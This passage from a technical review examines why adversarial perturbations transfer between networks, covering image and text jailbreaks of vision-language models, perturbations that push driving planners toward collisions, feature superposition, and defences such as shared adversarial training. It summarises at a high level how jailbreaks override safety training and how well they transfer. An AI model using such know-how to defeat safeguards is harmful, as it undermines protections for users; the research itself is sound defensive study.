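X-Transfer and UTAP are data-space attacks rather than representation-space attacks. Both measure their loss on embeddings, but they change only pixels, and every target network computes its own embedding from the changed image. Rotating a source encoder's embedding space would rotate the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images together, so the similarity used in the loss would stay the same. The transfer of these perturbations therefore fits the result of Gupta and colleagues and doesn't require the encoders to use the same directions.

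Image jailbreaks, which are pictures optimised to make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests, are harder to classify. Two studies from 2024 found that they didn't transfer between such models. Although these attacks change pixels, which should put them in data space, Gupta and colleagues treat them as resembling representation-space attacks. In the models they studied, a component called a projector converts the image encoder's output into vectors for a language model. They regard text as the language model's real data and the converted image as a change to its activations.

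Text attacks did transfer in their tests. They optimised a string of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others. Success on an unseen model ranged from 0% to 100%. There was some sign that rates were higher when the models shared a language model. The type of image encoder made little difference, but it could hardly have mattered because they gave the models no images in this test.

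Optimised perturbations of the projector's output vectors transferred between models, even though no two models represented the same photographs similarly at that point. The models' language components made the representations similar only in later layers. Transfer therefore can't depend on the models having similar representations where the attacker intervenes.

For an attack to transfer, everything after the point of intervention must respond to the change in a similar way in both networks. In the simple proof, only the weight vector w comes after that point, and the attack has the same effect on both networks exactly when w · (Qδ) = w · δ. For a pixel attack, the entire network comes after that point. This condition applies to both kinds of attack, and it doesn't depend on whether a picture counts as data.

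The distinction between attacks on data and attacks on representations is hard to test if a pixel attack that fails to transfer can be counted as an attack on representations. The pixel patterns of Huang and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues did transfer between vision-language models. Those attacks only had to change what an image appeared to show, whereas a jailbreak has to override the model's safety training on any harmful request. Gupta and colleagues note that other successful image attacks also differed from the failed ones in their goals or methods, and that it is unclear which difference matters.

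### Driving planners that don't share failures

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, found a clear failure of transfer between driving planners with much the same inputs and outputs. They attacked four planners: DiffusionDrive and three from the GTRS family (GTRS-DP, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense). Each planner turns images from three cameras into a bird's-eye feature map, scores every path in a fixed set of candidates, and picks the highest-scoring one. DiffusionDrive refines a small set of typical paths before scoring them, while the GTRS planners choose from thousands.

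The attack adds one perturbation to every frame from the front camera. Its loss rewards paths that continue forward regardless of other vehicles, drift sideways or brake suddenly. The researchers measured the damage with a driving score from 0 to 1, which drops to 0 if the path causes a collision or leaves the road. When tested on the same planner used to make it, a universal perturbation cut the score by between 28% (GTRS-Dense) and 76% (GTRS-DP). On GTRS-DP, it did slightly more damage than perturbations made for each frame separately.

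Bouzidi and colleagues tested each of four planners' perturbations on the other three, giving 12 source-target pairs. They report almost no transfer in the six pairs that involve DiffusionDrive. In the six pairs within the GTRS family, transfer was at best partial. The perturbation made on GTRS-DP lowered GTRS-Dense's score from 0.862 to 0.776, a relative drop of 10%, whereas GTRS-Dense's own perturbation lowered it to 0.57, a drop of about 34%. The perturbation made on GTRS-Dense lowered GTRS-DP's score from 0.875 to 0.808, a drop of 8%, whereas GTRS-DP's own perturbation lowered it by about 90%. GTRS-Aug's score fell by only 0.03 or 0.04 points under the perturbations made on the other two.

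The study's "attack success rate" gives the opposite impression. It counts every driving scenario in which the score falls at all, and it is 100% for the transfers just described. Collision rates show a smaller effect. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 79 scenes, which would mean that GTRS-Dense went from five collisions to eight under the GTRS-DP perturbation.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the partial transfer within the GTRS family to the planners' shared VoVNet-99 image encoder, cropping and resizing, and map-building module. DiffusionDrive uses a ResNet-34 and images half as wide and half as high. Shrinking a perturbed image averages neighbouring pixels, so fine detail that affects a GTRS planner may never reach DiffusionDrive's encoder. GTRS planners and DiffusionDrive also turn features into paths differently.

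This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate its parts, because the encoder, the resolution and the path selection all differ between the families. Resolution would be the easiest to isolate. If perturbations added after each planner's resizing still failed to transfer, the averaging of fine detail couldn't be the cause.

The results within the GTRS family also show that sharing an encoder architecture and preprocessing is not enough for strong transfer. One reason may be the attacker's objective. X-Transfer rewards any large change in an encoder's output, while this attack rewards a particular kind of unsafe path, which may depend on how each planner scores paths. Even when DiffusionDrive was the source model, an attack that only pushed its image features away from their normal values left its driving score unchanged. A perturbation could likewise disturb a second planner's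 features without changing which path it chooses.

Perturbations transferred slightly better from GTRS-DP to GTRS-Dense than in the other direction. The researchers credit GTRS-DP's 100 denoising steps, which they think make the perturbation disrupt features at several scales. But according to their implementation notes, they cut the process to five steps during the attack to save memory. The difference between the two drops, 0.086 and 0.067, is small enough that it may not need a special explanation.

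Attacks on these planners transferred far less than attacks on the driving models that use language, where patches made for one model usually kept most of their effect on another. Unlike the attacks on the planners, those patches were visible and made without gradients, and either difference could make a patch less specific to the model it was made for.

### How much vision models share

Transfer tests show how networks respond to attacks, but they reveal little about how much the networks have in common on ordinary images. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured this similarity across 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. Some were trained on labelled photographs, others on captions, and others without labels.

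They gave each model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in the layer before the output. From the distances between these activations, they calculated a table for each model of how similar every pair of photographs is. They approximated each table using 50 dimensions. A dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per photograph, and two photographs count as similar if they have high numbers on the same dimensions. One dimension might have high numbers for photographs of animals and another for photographs of red things. Because the dimensions refer to photographs instead of hidden units, the method can compare models of any width, and rotating a model's activations does not affect the result.

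To score a dimension, Mahner and colleagues pair it with one dimension in each of the other 161 models, choosing the one-to-one pairing that gives the best overall match between the two models. The agreement between two paired dimensions a and b is their squared cosine:

s(a, b) = (a · b)² / ( ‖a‖² ‖b‖² )

Suppose a dimension has the values 3, 1 and 0 for a dog, a cat and a teapot. Its agreement with the matched dimension in another model is 0.93 if that dimension has the values 3, 2 and 0, but only 0.01 if the values are 0, 1 and 3. The universality score is the average agreement over all the other models, adjusted so that matches expected by chance score about 0.

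The 162 models gave 8,100 dimensions, with scores from 0.0003 to 0.54, so even the most widely shared dimension is far from a perfect match in every model. Part of the shortfall comes from the method, since repeated runs on the same model agree only to about 0.84, and 0.54 is 64% of that ceiling. Because each score is an average, it also can't distinguish a dimension that half the models have almost exactly from one that all of them have roughly.

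Most models have both kinds of dimension. In 80% of the models, at least one dimension scored in the top quarter of all dimensions and at least one scored in the bottom quarter.

Raters could usually find a common theme in the widely shared dimensions. They looked at the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions, and found no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Eighty percent of the most shared dimensions grouped photographs by a kind of object or concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance.

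### What predicts universality

Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how universal its dimensions were on average. Among 64 networks trained on ImageNet, architecture had no statistically significant effect, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a fairly large effect. Six models trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of the dataset, scored about as high on universality as six matched models trained on the standard version.

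The training task did matter in one comparison. Mahner and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained on the same images for different tasks. Those that learned to recognise objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those that learned simple image processing, such as removing noise, had the least. Very narrow data also seems to reduce universality. In a separate group of four models, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, about half as much as those trained on varied objects. The study's summary that "no single inductive bias accounts for universality" is fair, but training can still make a difference.

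The universality of a model's dimensions correlated most strongly with how well the model predicted neural activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (0.74) and human judgments of which of three objects is the odd one out (0.76). Training models further to match human judgments raised universality in eight of nine cases.

These results are in tension with the idea that attacks transfer because networks share representations in general. Architecture made little measurable difference to universality, yet in the tests by Ye and colleagues, patterns from convolutional networks rarely fooled the largest DeiT transformer. One possible explanation is that transformers resemble one another more than they resemble convolutional networks, which a model's average score would not reveal because it doesn't show how well the model matches any particular other model. Another is that the scores measure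 how networks represent ordinary photographs near the end of the network, while a perturbation may exploit an earlier layer's response to patterns that no photograph contains.

### Similarity as a predictor of transfer

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) used CKA to measure similarity between many convolutional networks and compared it with how well attacks transferred between the same pairs. Similarity between architectures was moderate. Complex networks such as DenseNet scored lower than others, yet they were more vulnerable to some transferred attacks. This suggests that similarity to the source network is not the main cause of vulnerability, since the least similar networks should then have been the safest.

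The pathology models gave a comparable result, though with only two targets. The attack did less damage to the target with the more similar representations. A network's general fragility can easily hide the effect of similarity. To separate the two, a study would have to compare how often different sources fool the same target, so that the target's fragility stays constant.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, are more confident that CKA can help predict transfer. They propose that developers test a new model with attacks made on at least one similar and one dissimilar network, arguing that dissimilar networks will reveal weaknesses that similar ones miss. They suggest possible CKA thresholds of at least 0.55 for similar networks and at most 0.35 for dissimilar ones, since most convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57. Using both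 kinds of network is a sensible precaution even if CKA predicts transfer poorly, because it makes the test attacks more varied. But Cox and Bunzel present no experiments showing that choosing networks this way finds more weaknesses than picking them at random.

A single similarity score may be too coarse to explain which attacks transfer, because networks can share some features and not others. Robust features seem to transfer between models especially well, based on the diffusion-model tests by Li and colleagues. The effect of training networks on human judgments would also support this if people rely on robust features too.

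If the most widely shared features are robust, they may be poor targets for a faint perturbation, because small changes can't reverse them. An attacker would face a trade-off between features that are easy to change and features that other networks share. Larger perturbations and visible patches would ease this trade-off, since they can change features that faint perturbations can't.

### Whether universal perturbations act on shared dimensions

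A pixel attack can evidently transfer between networks that don't share a common internal code. The perturbation has to survive the target's preprocessing and cause the target to make an error. If the attacker wants a particular wrong answer, the pattern also has to count as evidence for the same thing in both networks. Two networks can meet these conditions without their activations pointing in the same directions, and high overall similarity doesn't guarantee that they will.

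The perturbations that do transfer may work through the dimensions that most models share. The universality scores can't show whether they do, because they come from ordinary photographs. Mahner and colleagues also found that widely shared dimensions contribute no more to a model's similarity structure than model-specific ones, so optimising an attack on one network may not favour the shared dimensions.

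A researcher could add a universal perturbation to a photograph, measure the perturbed photograph's similarity to the original 22,248 photographs in each network, and find the values on the existing 50 dimensions that best reproduce those similarities. Comparing these values with the clean photograph's would show which dimensions the perturbation had changed.

Finding that a perturbation moved the widely shared dimensions would prove little by itself. Those dimensions mostly represent kinds of objects, and they come from the layer just before the output, so almost any successful attack must disturb some of them. A more informative test would compare two sets of perturbations that fool the source network equally often, one that transfers and one, like Nakkiran's, that doesn't. If the transferable set alone moved matching dimensions in the same direction in both networks, that would be good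 evidence that the networks share more than the error. Even this test would miss features that a network stores in superposition, because this kind of decomposition can't recover them.

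## How overlapping feature directions could cause shared vulnerabilities

A layer that stores features in superposition has too few dimensions for all the feature directions to be at right angles, so some of them overlap. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attackers can exploit these overlaps, and that an attack transfers between networks whose features overlap in the same way. On this account, two networks that are quite similar overall might not share a vulnerability if different pairs of features overlap in each.

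### Superposition and interference

Suppose a layer's activations h are a sum of feature directions v, each multiplied by the strength a with which its feature is present. A later layer can read feature *j* by taking the inner product of h with that feature's direction. If all the directions have length one, the result is:

v_j · h = a_j + Σ over i ≠ j of a_i (v_j · v_i)

The correct reading is a_j, and the sum is interference from the other features. For example, if the directions for "wheel" and "window" have an inner product of 0.2, a picture with a wheel at strength 1 and no window still gives a reading of 0.2 for "window".

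Overlap between feature directions does little harm on ordinary images. Most features are absent from any one picture, and the network can learn to filter out readings below some threshold, such as 0.3. But an attacker can raise many absent features slightly at once. If 50 of them each have an inner product of 0.2 with "window", raising each by 0.05 adds 0.5 to the "window" reading, although each contributes only 0.01.

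Some overlap is unavoidable in common classifiers. ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 activations, so the directions for its classes can't all be perpendicular.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave the first evidence that overlapping feature directions matter for robustness. It used small networks that compress a list of features and then reconstruct it. As superposition formed, the networks' vulnerability to adversarial attacks more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. The paper also predicted that robust networks would perform worse because they would have to represent fewer features.

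### The best perturbation in a linear network

Stevinson and colleagues made the idea precise with an artificial classification task. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. An encoder matrix W_e compresses the inputs into *m* activations. The network scores each class by the inner product of the activations and that class's vector w. If there are more classes than activations, the class vectors have to overlap.

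One advantage of this task over photographs is that the researchers can recalculate the correct label after an attack. They counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

A perturbation δ changes the activations by W_e δ, so it changes the lead of class *b* over class *a* by (w_b − w_a) · W_e δ. For a perturbation of fixed length, this is largest when:

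δ ∝ W_eᵀ (w_b − w_a)

The most damaging direction in the activations is the difference between the two class vectors. The transpose of the encoder converts this direction into changes to the inputs. In the trained networks, the encoder represented the evidence for a class along nearly the same direction that the network used to score that class. The change to an input for class *i* is therefore roughly proportional to w_i · (w_b − w_a), which depends on how w_i overlaps with w_a and w_b.

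To illustrate the formula with numbers that are not from the study, suppose five classes have one input each and their directions are evenly spaced in a plane. The attacker wants the network to output "class 1" instead of "class 0".

| Class | Direction | Change in proportion to | Input before | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | −0.69 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 72° | +0.69 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
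| 2 | 144° | +1.12 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 216° | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 288° | −1.12 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The attack makes its largest changes to the inputs for classes 2 and 4, which are unrelated to the attacker's goal. It lowers the network's score for class 0 from 0.75 to 0.47 and raises its score for class 1 from 0.23 to 0.51. The network therefore predicts class 1, even though the input still contains more than twice as much evidence for class 0 as for any other class. If each class had its own perpendicular direction, class 1 could score higher than class 0 only if the input contained more evidence for it, and then class 1 would be the correct answer.

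The formula doesn't include the image, so in this linear network the best pattern for turning class 0 into class 1 is the same for every input. It always raises class 1's score relative to class 0's by the same amount. This makes it a universal perturbation for class 0, and it succeeds wherever class 0 was ahead by less than that amount. The striping that Jetley and colleagues found had much the same effect on CIFAR-10 images.

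The pattern in the example also raises the score of class 2 more than the score of class 1. If the pattern were strong enough, the network would classify every input as class 2, so the dominant label is not necessarily the attacker's target.

### Rotated and rearranged networks

If we rotate the encoder's directions and the class vectors together, every activation changes but every inner product stays the same. Stevinson and colleagues prove that the best perturbation stays the same too. In the example, turning all five directions by 90 degrees does not change the attack.

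Rearranging the classes does make a difference. Suppose a second network uses the same five directions but places class *i* at 144*i* degrees, so that class 1 is at 144°, class 2 at 288°, class 3 at 72° and class 4 at 216°. This network also labels the unperturbed input in the table correctly. If an attacker applies the changes from the table to it, the changes to classes 0 and 1 each add 1.25 to class 1's lead, and those to classes 2 and 4 each subtract 1.25. The total effect is exactly zero, compared with 3.45 in the original network.

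The two networks have the same number of classes, the same number of dimensions and the same average overlap. We therefore can't tell from the amount of superposition alone whether an attack will transfer between them. We would also need to know which classes overlap.

The rotation result fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that attacks on images can transfer where attacks on activations fail. In rotated copies of the five-class network, each copy's encoder converts the same input changes into a movement in the direction that works for the attack in that copy. A vector added directly to the activations bypasses the encoder, so it isn't rotated to match. In a copy rotated by 180 degrees, it would lower class 1's lead instead of raising it.

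Rotated copies compute the same function, so the two proofs are nearly equivalent in this respect. Neither proof alone explains why separately trained networks are so alike. Stevinson and colleagues propose that correlations in the training data cause the same features to overlap in different networks.

### What the synthetic experiments found

To check the formula, the researchers trained five networks for each of three combinations of class count and dimension, and attacked them with projected gradient descent. The average cosine similarity between the attacks and the predicted perturbations was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. For random directions, it was about zero. Adding a nonlinear step after the class scores hardly changed the results.

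This agreement is weaker evidence for the role of superposition than it looks. In a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two classes' scores, and projected gradient descent follows gradients, so they should agree whether or not the class vectors overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

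The experiments that changed the amount of superposition are more informative. When the number of dimensions equalled the number of classes, the class vectors became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength tested. When the researchers kept one class vector perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs. They also varied the number of classes in layers of two and five dimensions and measured the network's accuracy under attack.

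| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes crowds the dimensions but also makes the task harder, and the added difficulty could explain part of the decline along each row. It can't explain the difference between the rows, because accuracy under attack was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. With one class per dimension, accuracy is below 100% even though no attack succeeded without superposition. The networks may have misclassified some of these inputs before the attack, or the perturbation may have changed the correct label.

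To test transfer, Stevinson and colleagues varied which inputs tended to be active together in the training data. In one condition, all inputs were independent. In the second, the classes formed pairs whose inputs were active together, and in the third, they formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. They trained ten networks per condition and compared all 45 pairs of networks within each. The similarity column below is for six classes in two dimensions, and measures how well the cosines between class vectors in one network correlate with those in another.

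| Correlations in the data | Similarity of class arrangements | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Ring | 0.92 | 98% |

They explain the trend by suggesting that training reduces interference between features. Features that are often active together interfere most when their directions overlap, so training separates them. Independent features can take any direction, and each network arranges them differently. The ring allows essentially one good arrangement, apart from rotations.

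The researchers report that their models were over 95% accurate. Even the networks trained on independent inputs would therefore have agreed on most ordinary inputs, but attacks rarely transferred between them.

The three conditions also differ in their data, and correlated inputs might make any network easier to fool. Comparing pairs of networks within one condition would remove this difference. If the arrangement of classes explains transfer, attacks should transfer best between networks whose arrangements match.

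The idea that networks arrange features to avoid interference may also be too simple for realistic data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress records of which words appear in internet texts. They found that correlated features could cluster by meaning. The usual view of interference as harmful noise does not explain these clusters, which were more common with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Correlations could therefore still lead different networks to arrange features similarly, but those arrangements may not minimise overlap.

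### Changing superposition and changing robustness

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis looked for causal effects in both directions between superposition and adversarial vulnerability. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 activations and then reconstruct the features.

Gorton and Lewis first varied superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity, meaning how often each feature is absent. Sparser data leads to more superposition, because features that are rarely present together rarely interfere. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped markedly where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the sparsity also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make them underestimate the effect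 of superposition, since fewer active features should make a network more robust.

The next experiment changed robustness and measured superposition. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension at a given sparsity. In one comparison, features in an ordinary network overlapped about twice as much on average as those in an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which again suggests that robustness depends on how features are arranged as well as how many there are.

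In real classifiers, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether adversarial training affects superposition. They used ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet against attacks of different strengths. They estimated superposition with sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions while using only a few for each image. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could not change the superposition in a real classifier and measure the effect on its robustness, which would be the most direct test of whether superposition makes such a classifier vulnerable.

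The measurement in ResNet-18 is also indirect. Gorton and Lewis say they have no other explanation for why the activations became easier to rebuild. Adversarial training might instead make activations simpler in general, for example by making them respond less to fine detail. Shi and colleagues say such alternatives remain untested, which limits what the result shows about the number of features or their interference.

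Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active on each image. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 on clean images to 351 on images attacked with projected gradient descent, as one would expect if the attack raises many overlapping features at once. Under a simpler attack that takes a single gradient step, the average was 128. Either the simpler attack doesn't work by raising many features in this layer, or it raises them much less effectively.

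*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features. The evidence comes from a network like those of Gorton and Lewis, but with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level tested. Standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

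The setup makes this result almost inevitable. Elimadi multiplied the strong features by 6 and the weak ones by 0.2, and set the attack's length to a tenth of the average input's length. The attack therefore has a length of roughly 1, while a weak feature cannot exceed 0.2, so representing the weak features does little to help a network under attack. The inputs also have no class labels, so the weak features aren't non-robust in the sense used by Ilyas and colleagues, which requires a feature to predict a label.

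*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also uses sparse autoencoders, but with a different measurement, and concludes that its results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. It estimates an effective number of features from how evenly they share a layer's total activation. Adversarial training could raise this number while making the network more robust. It tended to raise the number on simple tasks with ample capacity, and to lower it on complex tasks or in small networks.

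Their measure may not capture the kind of superposition that matters to an attacker. It is the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of the activation. Ten features with equal shares count as ten, but if one has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, they count as only about 1.6. A network could therefore score higher by using the same features more evenly, without adding any or increasing their overlap. Both ways of estimating superposition in real networks depend on how well the autoencoder finds the network's features, so neither result is strong enough to refute the other.

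### Image classifiers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to the intervention that Gorton and Lewis could not make. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with an extra layer just before the class scores, and varied that layer's width from two to ten dimensions. The vectors for the ten classes must overlap in two dimensions but can all be perpendicular in ten.

For each successful attack, the researchers compared two quantities across the classes: how strongly the perturbation pushed each class's score, and how much each class's vector overlaps with the difference between the vectors for the original and wrong classes. They left out those two classes because the attack's goal already determines which way their scores move. For example, an attack that changed the network's classification from truck to car also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score,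 as predicted from the class vectors.

| Width of the layer | Average overlap of class vectors | Correlation between the two lists | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell steadily as the layer widened. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and with two other architectures. One of those architectures, ResNet-50, kept a clean accuracy of at least 94.5% on CIFAR-10 at every width, so poor accuracy in networks with narrow layers doesn't fully explain the trend.

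The correlation is evidence that attacks affect uninvolved classes predictably, but not that the overlaps make the attacks possible. A small perturbation changes each class's score by approximately the inner product of its class vector and the resulting change in the layer's activations. A successful attack has to move the activations towards the wrong class and away from the original one. In a two-dimensional layer, any such movement will also change the other scores in roughly the predicted proportions. Random perturbations large enough to cause the same errors would be a useful baseline.

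The results in the last column are a more serious problem for superposition as a general explanation of vulnerability. In the artificial task, removing the overlap stopped every attack. Here, widening the layer reduced the average overlap by about four-fifths, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points, and the relative performance drop increased from 80% to 85%.

Stevinson and colleagues instead conclude from the same figures that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a symptom of reduced capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, roughly in line with clean accuracy, while accuracy under attack stayed low. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the results don't show that the overlap of class vectors is responsible. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment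 didn't control, or from something else.

Weight decay can produce a similar effect without a narrow layer, because it leads the network to use fewer of its dimensions. With weight decay of 0.1, the setting from the main experiments, about 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, and the correlation between the two lists was 0.14. With weight decay of 2.0, the number of dimensions fell to six and the correlation rose to 0.79. The clearest effects occur in networks that researchers have deliberately constrained. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most where capacity is limited.

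The theory can explain why attacks transfer only if different networks also have similar overlaps. In the CIFAR-10 transformers, the pattern of overlaps was very consistent between random seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar vectors. For the artificial task, the researchers had compared this consistency with how well attacks transfer, but they didn't do so for the image classifiers.

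The consistency also disappeared when they started from a transformer pretrained on about 15 million ImageNet images. After further training on CIFAR-10, it was nearly 100% accurate, and its class vectors were about equally spaced, in an order that varied randomly between runs. If attacks still transferred between these networks, the arrangement of class vectors could not be the reason. But the networks would share most of their earlier layers, which could easily make attacks transfer for a different reason.

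### From single images to universal perturbations

These image experiments used perturbations made for one image at a time. The linear formula gives the same pattern for every image only because the encoder is a fixed matrix. In a deep network, a pixel's effect on the final activations depends on the rest of the image, so the best perturbation changes from image to image. A universal perturbation has to rely on whatever these image-specific perturbations have in common. The clustering of boundary normals in CaffeNet suggests that they have much in common, but it doesn't show that overlapping features are the reason.

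A researcher could test this by adding one universal perturbation to many photographs and measuring the average change in the last layer's activations. The researcher could then use that change and the network's class vectors to predict which scores should rise and by how much, and therefore which labels should dominate. A more demanding test would be to repeat the prediction for a second network, using its own class vectors and change in activations. If the first network's overlaps also predicted the second network's errors, and did so better when the two networks had similar arrangements of feature directions, this would be direct evidence that universal perturbations exploit shared interference.

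Class vectors can't fully explain the patterns that disrupt foundation models. X-Transfer and UTAP change an encoder's embedding without aiming at any class, and UTAP works on pathology encoders whose classifiers other people train afterwards. If superposition explains those results, the relevant overlaps must be between features inside the encoder, and nobody has a complete list of those features. Stevinson and colleagues made a first attempt to study them by applying sparse autoencoders to a CLIP encoder, but they present the results as exploratory.

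The theory offers a possible test of why similarity measures predict transfer poorly. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of one such measure, CKA, for networks that encode the same uncorrelated features in different ways. Under the assumptions of this analysis, the CKA score depends on the inner products between each network's feature directions. Two networks with identical features can therefore score lower than two that share only some features.

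In the linear model, those inner products determine the best attack, so CKA should predict transfer fairly well. It has not reliably predicted transfer between real convolutional networks. Their features may be too strongly correlated for the analysis to apply, or the attacks may depend on layers where nobody measured the similarity. To find where the prediction starts to fail, researchers could measure CKA and transfer in the artificial networks, then add correlated features and more layers one at a time.

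## Defensive uses of universal perturbations

A defender can compute universal perturbations as easily as an attacker can. Researchers have used them to train more robust networks, to inspect networks for theft or tampering, and to protect photographs from unwanted editing.

### Why ten fixed patterns don't protect a network

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a simple defence on VGG-F, the network their attack had fooled most often. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F and trained it for five more passes through the data. Each image had an even chance of staying clean or receiving one of the ten perturbations, and kept its correct label either way. They scaled the perturbation for each image to the smallest size that fooled the network, because this caused less overfitting than adding every perturbation at full strength.

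They then computed a new perturbation for the fine-tuned network under the same limit of 10. Its fooling rate was 76.2%, down from 93.7% before fine-tuning. When they repeated the procedure with ten new patterns, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

The network only has to learn to ignore ten patterns, which it can do without changing its response to the many others that would fool it. If the ten patterns share motifs, as Park and colleagues' results suggest they might, the pool is even less varied than it seems.

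The patterns also go out of date, because they are computed against the network before fine-tuning and stay the same while its weights change. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) suggests that this is why such defences help only slightly. The paper's method instead computes new perturbations at every training step.

### One perturbation for a group of images

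Mummadi and colleagues start from an inequality between three average losses. Here L is the loss on an image x with its correct label, and v is any perturbation within the limit:

E[ L(x) ] ≤ max over v of E[ L(x + v) ] ≤ E[ max over v of L(x + v) ]

The left side is the loss on clean images. The middle is the loss when the attacker must use one pattern for all images, and the right side is the loss when the attacker may use a different pattern for each. Suppose there are two images and only two patterns. Pattern A gives losses of 2.0 and 0.2 on the two images, and pattern B gives 0.4 and 1.6. An attacker who can use A on the first image and B on the second achieves an average loss of 1.8. An attacker who must use one pattern for both does best with A, which gives an average of 1.1.

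Ordinary adversarial training lowers a mixture of the left and right sides. Lowering the right side also protects against universal perturbations, but it trains the network against a stronger attacker than necessary, which reduces accuracy on clean images. Lowering the middle term directly would be too slow, because a good universal perturbation takes many images to compute and the network changes at every training step.

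Shared adversarial training is a compromise. It divides each batch into groups of *s* images and uses projected gradient descent to find one perturbation per group. With a batch of 128 and *s* = 64, there are two perturbations per batch. With *s* = 1, the method is ordinary adversarial training. The training loss is:

σ · (loss with shared perturbations) + (1 − σ) · (loss on clean images)

A larger σ puts more weight on robustness. The perturbations don't have to work on new images, since the method discards them after one use.

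The attacker's loss also needs a cap. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a search could raise the group's average loss by making the network extremely wrong about only a few images. Mummadi and colleagues cap the loss at −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, so pushing the correct label's probability below 0.2 doesn't raise it further.

The measure of robustness was the smallest l-infinity limit at which a universal perturbation caused errors on 75% of images. These attacks were computed on the finished networks, with full access to the weights.

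| Data and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Limit needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Standard | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Shared, no accuracy lost | about 93% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | Shared, some accuracy lost | 90% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, WRN-50-2 | Standard | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes, WRN-50-2 | Shared, no accuracy lost | about 78% | 15.0 |
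| 200 ImageNet classes, WRN-50-2 | Shared, some accuracy lost | 72.74% | 25.6 |

Sharing seems to account for the smaller part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training reached limits only about 5 lower at the same clean accuracy, so most of the gain over standard training comes from computing fresh perturbations as the weights change. Sharing adds almost no computation, because projected gradient descent needs a gradient for every image either way. Adversarial training took 189 seconds per pass through the data with or without sharing, while the fixed-pool defence took 3,118.

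The limits in the table are upper bounds on robustness, since a better search might succeed with a smaller perturbation. The searches ran for 20 steps on ImageNet and 200 on CIFAR-10, though each ImageNet step used many more images.

Mummadi and colleagues also tested segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The attacker wanted one pattern that, added to any scene, would make the network output the segmentation of a different, chosen scene. The attack succeeded at a perturbation limit of about 20 against an undefended network, 62.5 against one with ordinary adversarial training, and 111.7 against one with shared training. For perturbations made for a single image, ordinary training gave better protection than shared training, with limits of 11 and 5.9 respectively.

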